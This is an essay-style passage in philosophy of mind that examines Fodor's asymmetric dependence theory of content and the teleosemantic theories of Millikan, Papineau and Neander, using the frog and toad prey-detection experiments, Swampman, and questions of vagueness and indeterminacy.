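Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that Fodor's 1990 theory does not give conditions that are both sufficient and naturalistic. The flaw named in their title is that meaning can be robust without the asymmetry. Cummins describes a case that shows how this might happen, in which a disease disfigures mice so that they no longer look like mice, while shrews still look the way mice used to. The same could happen to horses, and it is one of three ways of interfering with the links to R.

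| What changes | Do horses trigger R? | Do cows at dusk trigger R? |
|---|---|---|
| Cows at dusk stop looking like horses | Yes | No |
| The horse-like look stops triggering R | No | No |
| Horses stop looking like horses | No | Yes |

If horses changed their appearance, they would no longer trigger R, but cows at dusk still would. Yet R would presumably still mean "horse", and applying it to a cow would still be a mistake.

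Cummins also concludes that, to get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the cow link by changing how cows look, but break the horse link by changing how the person responds to the look. If he treated both links alike, the asymmetry would vanish, because changing the response breaks both links, and changing either animal's appearance leaves the other animal's link intact. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against using two different rules, but he thinks a definition this contrived no longer explains why R means "horse".

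The 1990 definition gives Fodor a better reply than Cummins allows, because it compares only the worlds in which one animal triggers R and the other doesn't. The world where only horses trigger R seems nearer, since it requires one person to get better at recognising cows, while the world where only cows trigger R requires every horse to change. The mere possibility of the disease therefore doesn't refute the theory.

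Suppose the disease actually strikes. Horses then no longer cause R, so the first condition fails. Fodor can say that he offered only sufficient conditions, and that R may keep its meaning for some other reason. But if another reason is enough after the disease, it was probably enough before, and then the asymmetry was not what made R mean "horse".

Other causes seem to trigger R independently of horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa that a microelectrode in the brain could set off the relevant neurons whether or not horses do. The third condition covers only actual causes, so it isn't violated in someone who has never had such an electrode. Mariano still thinks that independent causes are common. Someone who remembers a tree with the letters "cow" carved in its bark might think of those letters on seeing the tree, whether or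 not cows bring them to mind. But this example concerns the written shape of a word. A defender could say that the tree produces the *thought* of a cow only because the word already means "cow".

### Horses or horse-looks?

Every route in the table passes through the horse-like look, which raises the distance problem again. If the look stopped triggering R, horses would stop triggering it too. But if horses lost the look, it could still trigger R, for example when a cow had it. The link from horses to R therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from the look to R, so the theory seems to imply that R means "horse-like look".

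Fodor again replies that the signs people use to recognise a horse are too open-ended to be what R means. The link from horses to R doesn't depend on any single look, since a whinny could cause R instead.

This excludes the look, but it may also exclude the horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the link from a particular look to R doesn't depend on the link from horses either, because the old look could go on triggering R even if horses came to look, sound and smell different. But the third condition requires the links from all other causes of R, including the look, to depend on the link from horses. If none of the links is fundamental, the theory gives R no content.

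A defender could appeal to nearness again. Perhaps the nearest world in which horses don't trigger R is one where the person has forgotten about them, and the look wouldn't trigger R there either. That sounds plausible for horses, but the reply makes the content of R depend entirely on how we measure the nearness of worlds.

### Perfect lookalikes

The cow at dusk is a fairly easy case, because a lamp or a few steps forward would reveal the mistake. Jones and colleagues describe a harder one, in which Disney's special-effects department makes up a donkey so well that a man mistakes it for a horse even on careful inspection. Since the donkey looks just like a horse, it would probably fail to trigger R only if something had gone badly wrong with his perception, and then horses would fail to trigger R too. Each causal link therefore depends on the other, and Jones and colleagues conclude that,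 on Fodor's theory, R means "horse or Disney donkey".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a different result in a similar case. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". If jadeite had stopped triggering the thought of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, so neither mineral can be the content. The wider category "jade" can't be the content either, because the law connecting jade with the thought would fail along with the law for either mineral. All the links depend on one another, so no candidate meets the third condition. By the same reasoning, R would have no content under the theory in the donkey case, rather than disjunctive content.

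Fodor added the second condition, about actual causes, to deal with lookalikes that nobody has met. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in ways that would show up inside a black hole, where no human could survive to measure them. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to think "water", so the condition excludes it from what the thought means. But if lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC, it has caused some of those thoughts, and the condition doesn't exclude it. Boghossian thinks "water" would still mean H₂O, and ABC would be an impurity.

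Requiring actual causes also has a drawback. If only laws mattered, a simple symbol could mean "unicorn", since there can be a law about what unicorns would cause. Under the requirement, no simple symbol can have that meaning, and the thought of a unicorn has to be built out of other thoughts.

Brook and Stainton (1997) report in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that Fodor had a different answer by 1994. He held that perfect twins of this sort don't occur in our world or in any world with similar laws. They think he may well be right. That would rule out ABC, but people really did confuse the two kinds of jade, and a film studio might produce the donkey.

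In those cases, though, some test would reveal the difference. A blood test would expose the donkey, and Jones could then respond only to horses. But the same test would also let him respond only to disguised donkeys. Fodor must explain why the world in which Jones responds only to horses is the nearer one.

### Does the dependence come from the meaning?

Fodor's explanation, which he gave for water and its imaginary twin XYZ, relies on people's intention to use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff as their local samples. In a world where the word applied only to H₂O, people would have to be able to tell the two liquids apart. In a world where it applied only to XYZ, they would need that ability and a different intention. The XYZ world involves one more change, so it is further from the actual world.

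An intention has content, and content is what the theory set out to explain. Fodor replies that he can count the change without describing it as a change of intention. Boghossian answers that the other changes each world requires may not be equal. A slight change to the tissue in people's nostrils might make XYZ stink, while making H₂O unmistakable might take enormous changes to human bodies or to the liquid. In purely physical terms, the XYZ world might then be nearer to ours, even with the changed intention. The only apparent reason to give the intention extra weight is its connection with meaning.

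According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics have made a more general charge of circularity. R is presumably a chemical event among neurons, and many things might be able to cause one, so it is unclear why a cow's power to do so should depend on a horse's. The natural explanation is that people mistake the cow for a horse, which they can do only if R already means "horse". Cummins likewise argues that Fodor has the explanation backwards. On Cummins's view, tokening R in response to a cow is wrong because R means "horse", and it would be wrong even if the dependence ran both ways.

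Fodor can reply, as he did about the mechanisms of recognition, that the dependence only has to exist, whatever sustains it. There is even a non-semantic explanation, since cows at dusk trigger R by producing the same look as horses. But this explains why both animals need that look to trigger R. It doesn't explain why cows' triggering R depends on horses' triggering it, which is the dependence Fodor needs.

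### Could anyone establish the dependence?

A record of what has triggered R can't establish asymmetric dependence, because the horse link and the cow link were both intact when the record was made. An experimenter would have to break each link and see whether the other survived. The cow link is fairly easy to break by teaching someone to recognise cows at dusk, and the experimenter can then check that horses still trigger R.

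The result of breaking the horse link depends on where the experimenter breaks it. Destroying the brain's response to horse-like shapes would stop both horses and cows at dusk from triggering R, as Fodor's theory requires. But the result would be the same if R meant "horse or cow at dusk" or "horse-like look". If the experimenter disguised the horses instead, cows at dusk would still trigger R, which looks like evidence against the theory. To discount that result, Fodor has to say that disguising the horses involves a more distant possible world, and no experiment measures that distance. Researchers can cut links much more precisely in an artificial neural network than in a brain, but they would still have to choose where to cut.

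The third condition also covers every other actual cause of R, and background beliefs can turn almost anything into a cause. Boghossian's example is someone in Australia who sees a currawong and thinks "magpie". The person may believe that Australia has no currawongs, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. To establish that only magpies could trigger the thought in a given situation, one would have to rule out every combination of beliefs that might lead to it from something else. There are endlessly many such combinations, and identifying them would already require a theory of what gives beliefs their content.

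Fodor thought that one could know laws without first running such tests. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as holding that laws are more basic than claims about what would happen if things were different, and that one can know a law without knowing which of these claims it supports. That may be right about laws in general, but it doesn't explain how an experimenter could discover that one law depends on another.

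### How philosophers judge Fodor's attempt

Rønning's master's thesis treats Fodor's theory as the best proposal available for explaining meaning naturalistically, but concludes that it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. In *Coping with informational atomism*, Jacob (2020) objects to Fodor's wider view that a symbol gets its content from its links to the world, independently of other symbols. One of his objections is that this view deprives content of the causal role people expect it to have. The journal article *Fodor'un Asimetrik Bağımlılık Teorisi* defends Fodor's theory, arguing that he can meet three challenges to it, including "wild causation".

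Philosophers have argued about whether the search for a naturalistic theory of content has failed. In a blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reported that three people connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, had told him it was accepted wisdom there that the search had failed. Piccinini disagreed, and thought that Fodor, Dretske and others had made important progress. Two of the people in that conversation, Frances Egan and Kenneth Aizawa, replied with the narrower claim that none of the existing theories picks out contents as precise as those of thoughts, and that minor adjustments wouldn't fix this. A blog discussion is weak evidence of what the field believes.

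In Egan's example, whenever a cow causes a thought, so does an undetached part of the cow. The same is true of horses, and there seems to be no way to break one causal link and keep the other. By 1994 Fodor had a reply, which Brook and Stainton explain using rabbits but which applies equally to horses. An attached ear is part of a horse and also part of the front half of a horse. So if someone's word "horse" meant "horse part", that person should sometimes agree that a thing is both "a horse" and "the front half of a horse". People who mean "horse" never agree to this. The test may distinguish the two contents, but it relies on which inferences a person accepts, whereas the original theory relied only on what causes what.

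## Can biological function fix what a state means?

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which what a state means depends on its function, or on the function of the system that makes or uses it. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it can no longer pump, and a state can likewise be false when something fails to perform its function. Dretske's later theories belong to this family, but he doubted that his bacteria, which can't learn, could misrepresent anything. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander let natural selection fix content as well as learning, so even an inborn state can be false. They disagree about which function counts, and the usual test case is a frog that snaps at a pellet as readily as at a fly.

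### What a heart is for

The functions in these theories are *etiological*, meaning that they depend on causal history. A trait's function is to do whatever past traits of its kind did that explains why selection, or some similar process, kept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Neander's version for bodily traits. A trait's function is to do what earlier traits of its type did to help an organism's ancestors pass on their genes, provided that this is why natural selection favoured the genes behind the trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept ancestors alive, so only pumping is their function.

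A trait can therefore have a function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. The theories discussed so far had trouble accounting for this difference between what a state is supposed to do and what it does. Information in Dretske's strict sense can't be false, so it can't by itself explain misrepresentation. Jacob, in *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, credits teleological theories with solving this puzzle by appealing to functions, which can go unfulfilled.

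"Supposed to" has no moral force here, because calling a gland defective only compares it with its predecessors. That comparison can become outdated if a trait's function changes. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs were for flying, but penguins' flippers aren't for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for.

### From a function to a correctness condition

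Millikan's theory shows most clearly how a function can determine when a state is true. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, which uses the representation to guide what it does next. The two can be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and a set of muscles, or they can be separate animals. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and beavers that hear the splash dive for cover. Four steps lead from the consumers' history to the content of the splash.

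1. Find out what the consumers' response did in the past that explains why selection kept it. Beavers that dived at a splash escaped from predators.
2. Ask what had to be the case on those occasions for the response to have this effect. There was danger nearby.
3. That condition is the content. A splash at a certain place and time means that there is danger at that place and time.
4. Compare the content with the present situation. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping its tail, the splash is false and the other beavers waste their energy.

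The third step gives every splash a content, even one in a place where no beaver has splashed before, because the same rule links where a beaver splashes to where the danger is. Honeybee dances follow a richer rule, in which the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. A dance that no bee has performed before can therefore still be right or wrong.

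None of these steps asks how often splashes and danger go together. Suppose that a dive costs a beaver one unit of energy, that a predator costs it the equivalent of 100, and that diving always works. If p is the probability of danger given a splash, diving pays whenever

100p > 1,

that is, whenever danger accompanies more than one splash in a hundred. Beavers could therefore go on diving for thousands of generations while nine splashes out of ten were false alarms. The splash would still mean danger, because only the occasions with danger explain why diving survived. Dretske's early definition would deny that such a splash carries the information that there is danger, and a theory based on the best correlation would look for something that fits the false alarms as well.

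Millikan calls the conditions of past success *Normal*, with a capital N to show that she doesn't mean "usual", since Normal conditions can be rare. Bergman (2024) explains in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that a condition is Normal if it is of the same type as those that were present when an ancestor succeeded and that help explain the success.

### Flies, pellets and strips of black

Frogs hunt by sight. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, so that everything else could vary with little effect. The fibres responded mostly to the pattern of local differences in light across a patch of the retina,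 rather than to the amount of light. They distinguished four types of fibre, which run to the brain as separate channels.

The signal that interests philosophers occurs when a small dark object moves in certain ways across the frog's view. This report calls it the *snap signal* because it leads the frog to shoot out its tongue. Both a fly and a pellet flicked past the frog set it off.

Later experiments on toads, on which Neander relies, showed more exactly what sets off such a signal. The biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and others presented common toads with moving shapes instead of prey. In one series that Wang and Ewert describe, the shapes were black and moved at a constant speed against a white background. Toads are attracted to a strip that moves lengthwise, as a worm crawls, but much less to an equally dark and equally large strip that moves with its long side across the direction of travel.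 Changing the speed didn't generally alter this preference. Toads responded less definitely to a small square, which attracted them more when it moved in steps than when it moved continuously, and most at one or two steps a second.

Physiologists recording from toads' brains found cells whose activity matched this behaviour. These cells, called T5(2) cells, are in the optic tectum, which receives signals from the eye. Cells at earlier stages were also sensitive to an object's shape and movement, but the T5(2) cells responded selectively in the way the toads did. Wang and Arbib describe a T5(2) cell's firing as a signal that a worm-like stimulus is present in the cell's part of the view.

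"Worm-like" is an intended label in the sense introduced earlier, and Wang and Ewert call it laboratory jargon. The label covers caterpillars, beetles, woodlice and millipedes that move along the length of their bodies, as well as the experimenters' strips, which no toad could digest. Every party to the dispute can accept the experiments' detailed results about what makes the cells fire. Whether the cells misrepresent an inedible strip depends on whether they represent how it looks and moves or its value to the toad as food.

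### What the tongue needs

For Millikan, the consumer of the snap signal is the set of mechanisms that move the frog's tongue and catch prey. The consumer's function is to provide food, because that is how it helped earlier frogs. It could do this in the Normal way only if there was food where the signal directed the tongue. The signal therefore means something like "frog food here now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

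This also gives an answer to the distance problem for a state that the frog never had to learn. Whenever a fly causes the signal, light from the fly and the pattern on the frog's retina are links in the causal chain, but neither feeds the frog. The fly at the start of the chain explains the frog's survival.

The frog needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but nobody thinks that the snap signal means "the air is breathable". Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that a condition belongs to the content only if it is specific to the signal. Oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs, so it is not part of the content.

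Another version of the problem is harder to answer. Ancestral frogs did not benefit from catching infected flies, or flies next to a hungry crow. Past successes all involved uninfected flies with no crow nearby, which suggests that the content should be "uninfected food here, and no crow". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing signals that match such a condition only if information about it reached the eye, and none does. This seems right about the frog, but it uses the limits of the producer to correct a content derived from the consumer. Millikan's later work gives the producer more weight than her early papers did, and she rejects the common description of her theory as one in which only consumers determine content.

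The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some colour-blind kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the hill-climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means something like "no snorf this way", because climbing was useful for avoiding snorf. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. It would even approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

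Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state needn't represent what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent that food lies in some direction, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. This is true of why selection favoured the climb, but it is less clear that avoiding predators is the kimu's own reason for climbing.

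### What would satisfy the desire

Papineau also explains a state's content by how the state is used, but for creatures with beliefs and desires he starts with the desires. A desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing, through evolution or learning. A belief's truth condition is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief and a desire will satisfy that desire. If I walk to the fridge because I want food, the belief I act on is true if there is food in the fridge.

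This applies naturally to the cow at dusk. Suppose someone wants to ride, R occurs, and the person sets off across the field with a saddle. The plan would succeed if the animal were a horse, but it fails because the animal is a cow, so R was false. But a person who only wanted shelter from the wind could stand behind either animal. Papineau therefore seems to need R to work with a range of desires, some of which only a horse would satisfy.

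Critics have attacked the theory's accounts of both desire and belief. Someone may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, a desire with no history of selection. Others want sunny weather, though wanting it has never brought it about. Papineau can reply that selection fixes the content of some basic desires and beliefs, and that people build new desires from the concepts in them. Beliefs raise a different problem, because a single action, such as walking to the fridge, depends on many beliefs at once, including beliefs about where the fridge is. Papineau proposes to give truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then compare sets that share a member. But true beliefs don't guarantee success, because an action may also depend on conditions about which the person has no beliefs.

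A frog probably has no beliefs or desires in this sense. In 1998 Papineau doubted that such a simple creature's states had determinate contents, but his later, more general account covers them. His example in *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles and look down at the call for snakes. Each call is true when the response to it would be appropriate to the monkey's survival. On this account a snap of the frog's tongue succeeds when it catches something the frog can eat, so Papineau would seem to agree with Millikan that the pellet causes a mistake.

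### What the eye can respond to

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. To *respond* to something, in her sense, is to do something because that thing caused it, and a sensory system can have the function of responding to one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her conditions for a sensory state R to mean that some feature C is present. (Neander adds a requirement about similarity that makes no difference here.)

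1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer to the brain, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The second condition is her answer to the distance problem. A frog's eye responds to light in order to respond to the object that reflects it, not the other way round. Like Fodor, she relies on a one-way relation, but hers concerns why selection favoured the responses, so she doesn't need to compare distant possible worlds.

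The first condition keeps her reasoning from extending to food, even though responding to small dark things was a means of eating. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, and selection can't have favoured ancestral eyes for a sensitivity they never had. A visible configuration did affect them, so the snap signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing here". For the same reason, the signal isn't about infections or crows, and the kimu's state means that something is red.

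Neander's theory leaves some room for error, though critics have complained that it leaves too little. The frog's signal would be false if something large and looming set it off, and a frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Error can also occur in a healthy person, as when a colour illusion produces a state whose function is to respond to red.

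Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether Neander's second condition fits with the rest of her theory. Todd Ganson raises a different objection. Some visual cues correlate with distance but aren't caused by it, so it is hard to see how a system that uses them could respond to distance in Neander's sense.

### Does the frog make a mistake?

The two main contents lead to the same verdict in two of the three cases below.

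| Event | "Frog food here" (Millikan) | "Small, dark, moving thing here" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy frog snaps at a fly | True | True |
| A healthy frog snaps at a pellet | False | True |
| A frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at a hand | False | False |

If someone flicked a hundred pellets past a healthy frog, the frog would make a hundred mistakes on Millikan's theory and none on Neander's. Yet Millikan and Neander can both accept that the frog's eye and tongue are working properly. Millikan distinguishes malfunction from failure caused by the surroundings, so on her theory a healthy frog can still produce a false signal. Neander holds that the frog represents its surroundings correctly, even though it gets nothing to eat.

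Which view is better depends partly on what we want content to do. Bergman lists three things philosophers expect of it: to set a standard that a state can fail to meet, make sense of the resulting behaviour, and pick out something the state carries information about. "Frog food here" makes better sense of the frog's snapping, since there is little point in catching something merely because it is small and dark. "Small, dark, moving thing here" better describes what the signal depends on.

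Neander's main argument concerns scientific explanation. A biologist studying how a toad picks out its prey needs to explain why a strip attracts the toad in one orientation but not when turned sideways. The strip is inedible either way, so referring to food won't explain the difference, but referring to shape and direction of movement does. Theories of vision also generally hold that the brain represents the surfaces of things before hidden properties such as their value as food. Withrington similarly argues that contents based on benefit don't match those that researchers in animal behaviour ascribe on independent grounds, and extends the point to signals between animals.

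I find this persuasive as an account of how the toad tells one strip from another, but less so as an account of why it does. A defender of Millikan can accept everything the biologist reports about shapes and treat it as a description of how the toad detects food, just as a doctor detects a fever by reading a thermometer. Neander could answer that a doctor has separate thoughts about the thermometer and the fever, and nobody has found a separate state in the toad that is about food.

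### Could selection tell a fly from a "fly or pellet"?

Fodor thought that an appeal to selection could not settle such questions. Suppose that ancestral frogs never encountered pellets. Then everything they caught that was a fly or a pellet was in fact a fly, so if snapping at flies helped them survive, snapping at things that were flies or pellets did too. The history of selection is the same under either description. The function of the frog's signal could just as well be to detect things that are flies or pellets, in which case the signal is true when a pellet sets it off.

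In 1990 Fodor made this argument using two descriptions of what a frog snaps at, "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing". He assumed for the sake of argument that all flies in the frog's surroundings were small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there was. If people can then describe the frog's function either way, and content depends on which description they choose, content isn't a natural fact about the frog.

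According to Artiga's *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, by far the most common answer uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size lets them through. So two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause.

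One can apply the distinction by asking what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. Suppose that pellets had fallen on the ancestral ponds in place of flies. Frogs that snapped at them would have starved, and selection would not have kept the snap signal. Being a fly or a pellet was not enough to feed a frog, so "fly or pellet" was not the property that mattered. This seems to me a good answer to Fodor on the disjunction, because the theorist doesn't have to say in advance that pellets are mistakes, only that they aren't nutritious.

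The same test does less well with the other pair of candidates.

| Imagined change in the frogs' past | Would selection have kept the snap signal? |
|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things were not nutritious | No, because catching them would not have fed a frog |
| Nutritious things were large, pale and still | No, because the signal would not have occurred when food was near |
| Some other edible insect, just as small and dark, took the place of flies | Yes |

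The last row counts against "fly", since it made no difference to a frog which kind of insect it ate. But the first two rows show that the prey's look and its value as food both helped to explain the frog's success. Neander describes antelopes that acquire an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them graze on higher ground, which improves their diet, and so on until they have more young. Selection favours the altered protein for all these effects. Traits generally have long chains of effects like this, and if a trait's function includes the whole chain, it doesn't single out one link as a state's content.

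This difficulty would remain without Fodor's assumption that the properties always went together, for example if many of the small dark things in the pond were seeds. Millikan and Neander therefore need more than the idea of selection to reach the different contents they assign. Millikan chooses the link that the consumer depends on, and Neander the link that the producer responds to.

Fodor's defenders can also put the objection in terms of probability. Where frogs hunt, a small black speck that moves in the right way is probably a fly, so a frog that swallows such specks will probably swallow flies. The content "black speck" would then explain the success of snapping as well as "fly" does. Millikan replies that this explanation is statistical, and that a function requires a causal one. Snapping at specks is likely to succeed because many of them are flies, but eating the flies is what keeps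 the frog alive.

Other philosophers look for a content between the two extremes. Nicholas Agar combines the properties and suggests "small, dark, moving frog food", which makes the signal false when a pellet sets it off. Manolo Martínez proposes that the content is something like "fly", the natural kind that explains why the look and the nutrition so often occur together. The signal is then also false when a pellet triggers it, but presumably also when an edible beetle of the same size does. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that earlier solutions all fail and bases an alternative on what explains how the mechanism works. Others accept that more than one candidate remains.

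The frog case is far from settled. Millikan published another article on it, "Teleosemantics and the Frogs", in *Mind & Language* in February 2024, forty years after her first book (Millikan, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024).

### The cow is not a pellet

Unlike a frog's snap signal, our states that represent horses and telephones are not innate. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes the common objection that teleosemantics might explain frogs and monkeys but can't explain contents that played no part in evolution. Among its defenders, Papineau and Dretske reply that learning can fill the role of natural selection, and Justin Garson argues that the brain also carries out a kind of selection when it keeps some connections at the expense of others.

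Millikan adds that a new thing can derive its function from the mechanism that produces it. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on. If it sits on a tablecloth with an unfamiliar pattern, the colours that appear have the function of matching that cloth, even though no chameleon has displayed them before. In the same way, a mechanism that evolved to form concepts could give a new concept the function of corresponding to horses.

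Suppose R acquired its function in some such way, and the person uses R mainly to find animals to ride. In the 1,000 encounters described earlier, R occurred at 500 horses and 20 cows at dusk. The horses explain all the successes that kept R in use, and the cows explain none. On Millikan's theory, R therefore means "horse", even though "horse or cow at dusk" fits the record perfectly. The cow tokenings are false, however many there were. If the person had used R only to keep clear of animals that kick, the cows would also have contributed to its success, and R might mean something broader.

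On Neander's theory too, responding to the cow may be a mistake, although responding to the pellet is not. The pellet really is small, dark and moving, whereas the cow only looks horse-shaped because the light is poor. If R's function was to respond to horse-shaped things, R was false at dusk. The donkey that a film studio has disguised as a horse is more like the pellet, because it does have the relevant visible features. However, Neander offers her theory only for sensory states, and R may be a concept, which would need a further account.

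Taking functions from learning also partly answers Stich's question about the birds that avoid both monarchs and viceroys, since avoidance was worth learning only because monarchs taste foul. But this approach has trouble when a rat learns to avoid a harmless food, because no past benefit fixes what the rat's state means.

### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on history, and Donald Davidson described a creature that has none. In his 1987 thought experiment, particles collide by accident in a swamp and form Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman would talk about philosophy and greet Davidson's friends, and nobody could tell the two apart. But nothing selected or designed him and he has never learned anything, so on an etiological theory his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. If he cried "horse!" at a cow across a field at dusk, he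 would therefore not be mistaken, although Davidson would be if the same neurons fired in him.

Many people find it incredible that something without the right history couldn't represent anything. Neander and Millikan reply that the intuition is natural but false. In 1700 it was natural to think that water might turn out to be something other than H₂O, but on a widely held view it could not have, because to be water is to be H₂O. Being a representation might similarly consist in having a certain history, as being someone's offspring does. Dretske tried to make the result easier to accept by imagining a copy of his car assembled by chance in a whirlwind. The pointer on the copy's fuel gauge may move as the tank empties, but it isn't there to indicate anything.

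The comparison is less convincing for a mind than for a car. If Swampman has conscious experiences, as many philosophers would expect of an exact copy, something may look red to him, and that experience seems to have content. Dretske denied that an exact copy must share the original's experiences. Neander and Papineau hold that a creature could have experiences without having states that represent anything.

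Papineau has also argued that Swampman does not threaten teleosemantics, because Swampman is merely possible. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what representation is in the actual world, just as a chemist's claim about water is about the stuff in actual rivers. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who allows even a possible Swampman to have thoughts has given up trying to explain what content consists in.

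A theorist can also avoid the problem by defining function without appeal to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Swampman's eyes then have functions from the moment he appears, and he can be wrong about the cow. Similarly, the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* ascribes meaning to Swampman's thoughts because the aim of matching the world explains them well, just as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's moves. Such theories need a rule for which possible benefits count. A frog would do better if it spat out pellets instead of swallowing them, but it would do better still if its eyes could detect infected flies, which no frog's eyes have ever done.

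## When is an unexpected response vague, indeterminate or wrong?

Millikan and Neander disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Both think the question has an answer, but it may not. The content of the frog's snap signal might be vague, with the pellet as a borderline case. Or the content might be indeterminate, in that the signal has several contents at once, some true of the pellet and some false. Vagueness and indeterminacy are easy to confuse because neither allows a plain yes or no.

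### Borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are textbook examples, but "dusk" is vague too. Noon isn't dusk and half an hour after sunset is, but no one can say exactly when dusk begins. The content "horse or cow at dusk" is therefore vague as well as disjunctive. If a cow triggers R when the light has only just begun to fade, it may be unclear whether a tokening with that content is true.

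Philosophers disagree about where the unclarity comes from. According to *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine defended in 1975, a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, precise definitions that respect its clear cases. On one sharpening dusk begins five minutes after sunset, on another six, and so on up to, say, twenty. A statement is true if every admissible sharpening makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise neither. Ten minutes after sunset, "it is dusk" is neither true nor false, but "either it is dusk or it isn't" is true, because every sharpening makes one half of it true. The problem, Bergman notes, is that the set of admissible sharpenings has its own sharp edge, at exactly twenty minutes, and nobody can find that edge either. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*.

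Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we cannot know where they lie. On his account, dusk begins at a particular second, so the tokening caused by the cow is either true or false, and the case is unclear only because we don't know which. This keeps logic simple, but many people doubt that our use of "dusk" could pick out one second rather than the next. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, calls the view meticulously argued but not widely accepted.

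On a third account, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. Ten minutes after sunset, "it is dusk" might be true to degree 0.5, which would make R's tokening half true. In the usual version, an "and" statement is as true as its less true part. "It is dusk and it isn't" therefore also gets 0.5, which seems too high for a contradiction. Exact degrees also bring back the problem of sharpness, since it is hard to see what would make the degree 0.5 rather than 0.51.

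### A response at half strength

If truth comes in degrees, the strength of a response might seem to indicate how true it is. Suppose the neurons behind R fire 100 times a second at a horse in daylight and 50 at an animal at dusk. Perhaps R means something like "horse-like animal", and the animal at dusk is a borderline case.

The same figure could express uncertainty about a perfectly sharp category. Suppose that the person has met 20 horses and 20 cows that looked just like this in the dusk. The probability that the animal is a horse, given its look, is then

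20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5.

Neurons whose firing rate followed this probability would fire at half their full rate even though the animal is entirely a cow, just as a 50 per cent chance of rain doesn't mean that it will half rain. Response strength might also depend on what is at stake. The toads that showed less interest in a small square than in a strip may have treated the square as a borderline worm, a less likely meal or a smaller meal.

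Giving the animal a better look can help to separate these possibilities. If the firing expressed uncertainty, it should move towards 0 for a cow or 100 for a horse when a lamp is lit. A borderline case stays borderline in any light, just as a more accurate clock doesn't settle whether ten minutes after sunset is dusk. But a response that stays at half strength doesn't prove vagueness, because an animal with poor eyes may never get the evidence it needs. And if Williamson is right, vagueness is itself a kind of uncertainty that no evidence removes.

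An all-or-nothing response doesn't show that its content is sharp. A council might install a street lamp to come on at dusk. The lamp's sensor switches at one exact level of light, but that doesn't give "dusk" an exact boundary.

### Several contents at once

A theory of content of the kind discussed so far sets, for each possible content P, a condition that a vehicle must meet to have P. Bergman calls a theory *semantically indeterminate* if some vehicle meets the conditions for two or more contents. Each of these contents is a *candidate*, and together they make up the vehicle's *indeterminacy profile*.

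He illustrates the definition with a deliberately bad theory, on which a thought means that P whenever the fact that P helped to cause it. Someone visiting his parents for Christmas thinks that his mother is tall. Her height and his visit both helped to cause the thought, so on this theory it means both that she is 180 cm tall and that he is at his parents' house for Christmas. But even this bad theory limits the range of candidates. The thought doesn't mean that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, because that fact presumably played no part in causing it.

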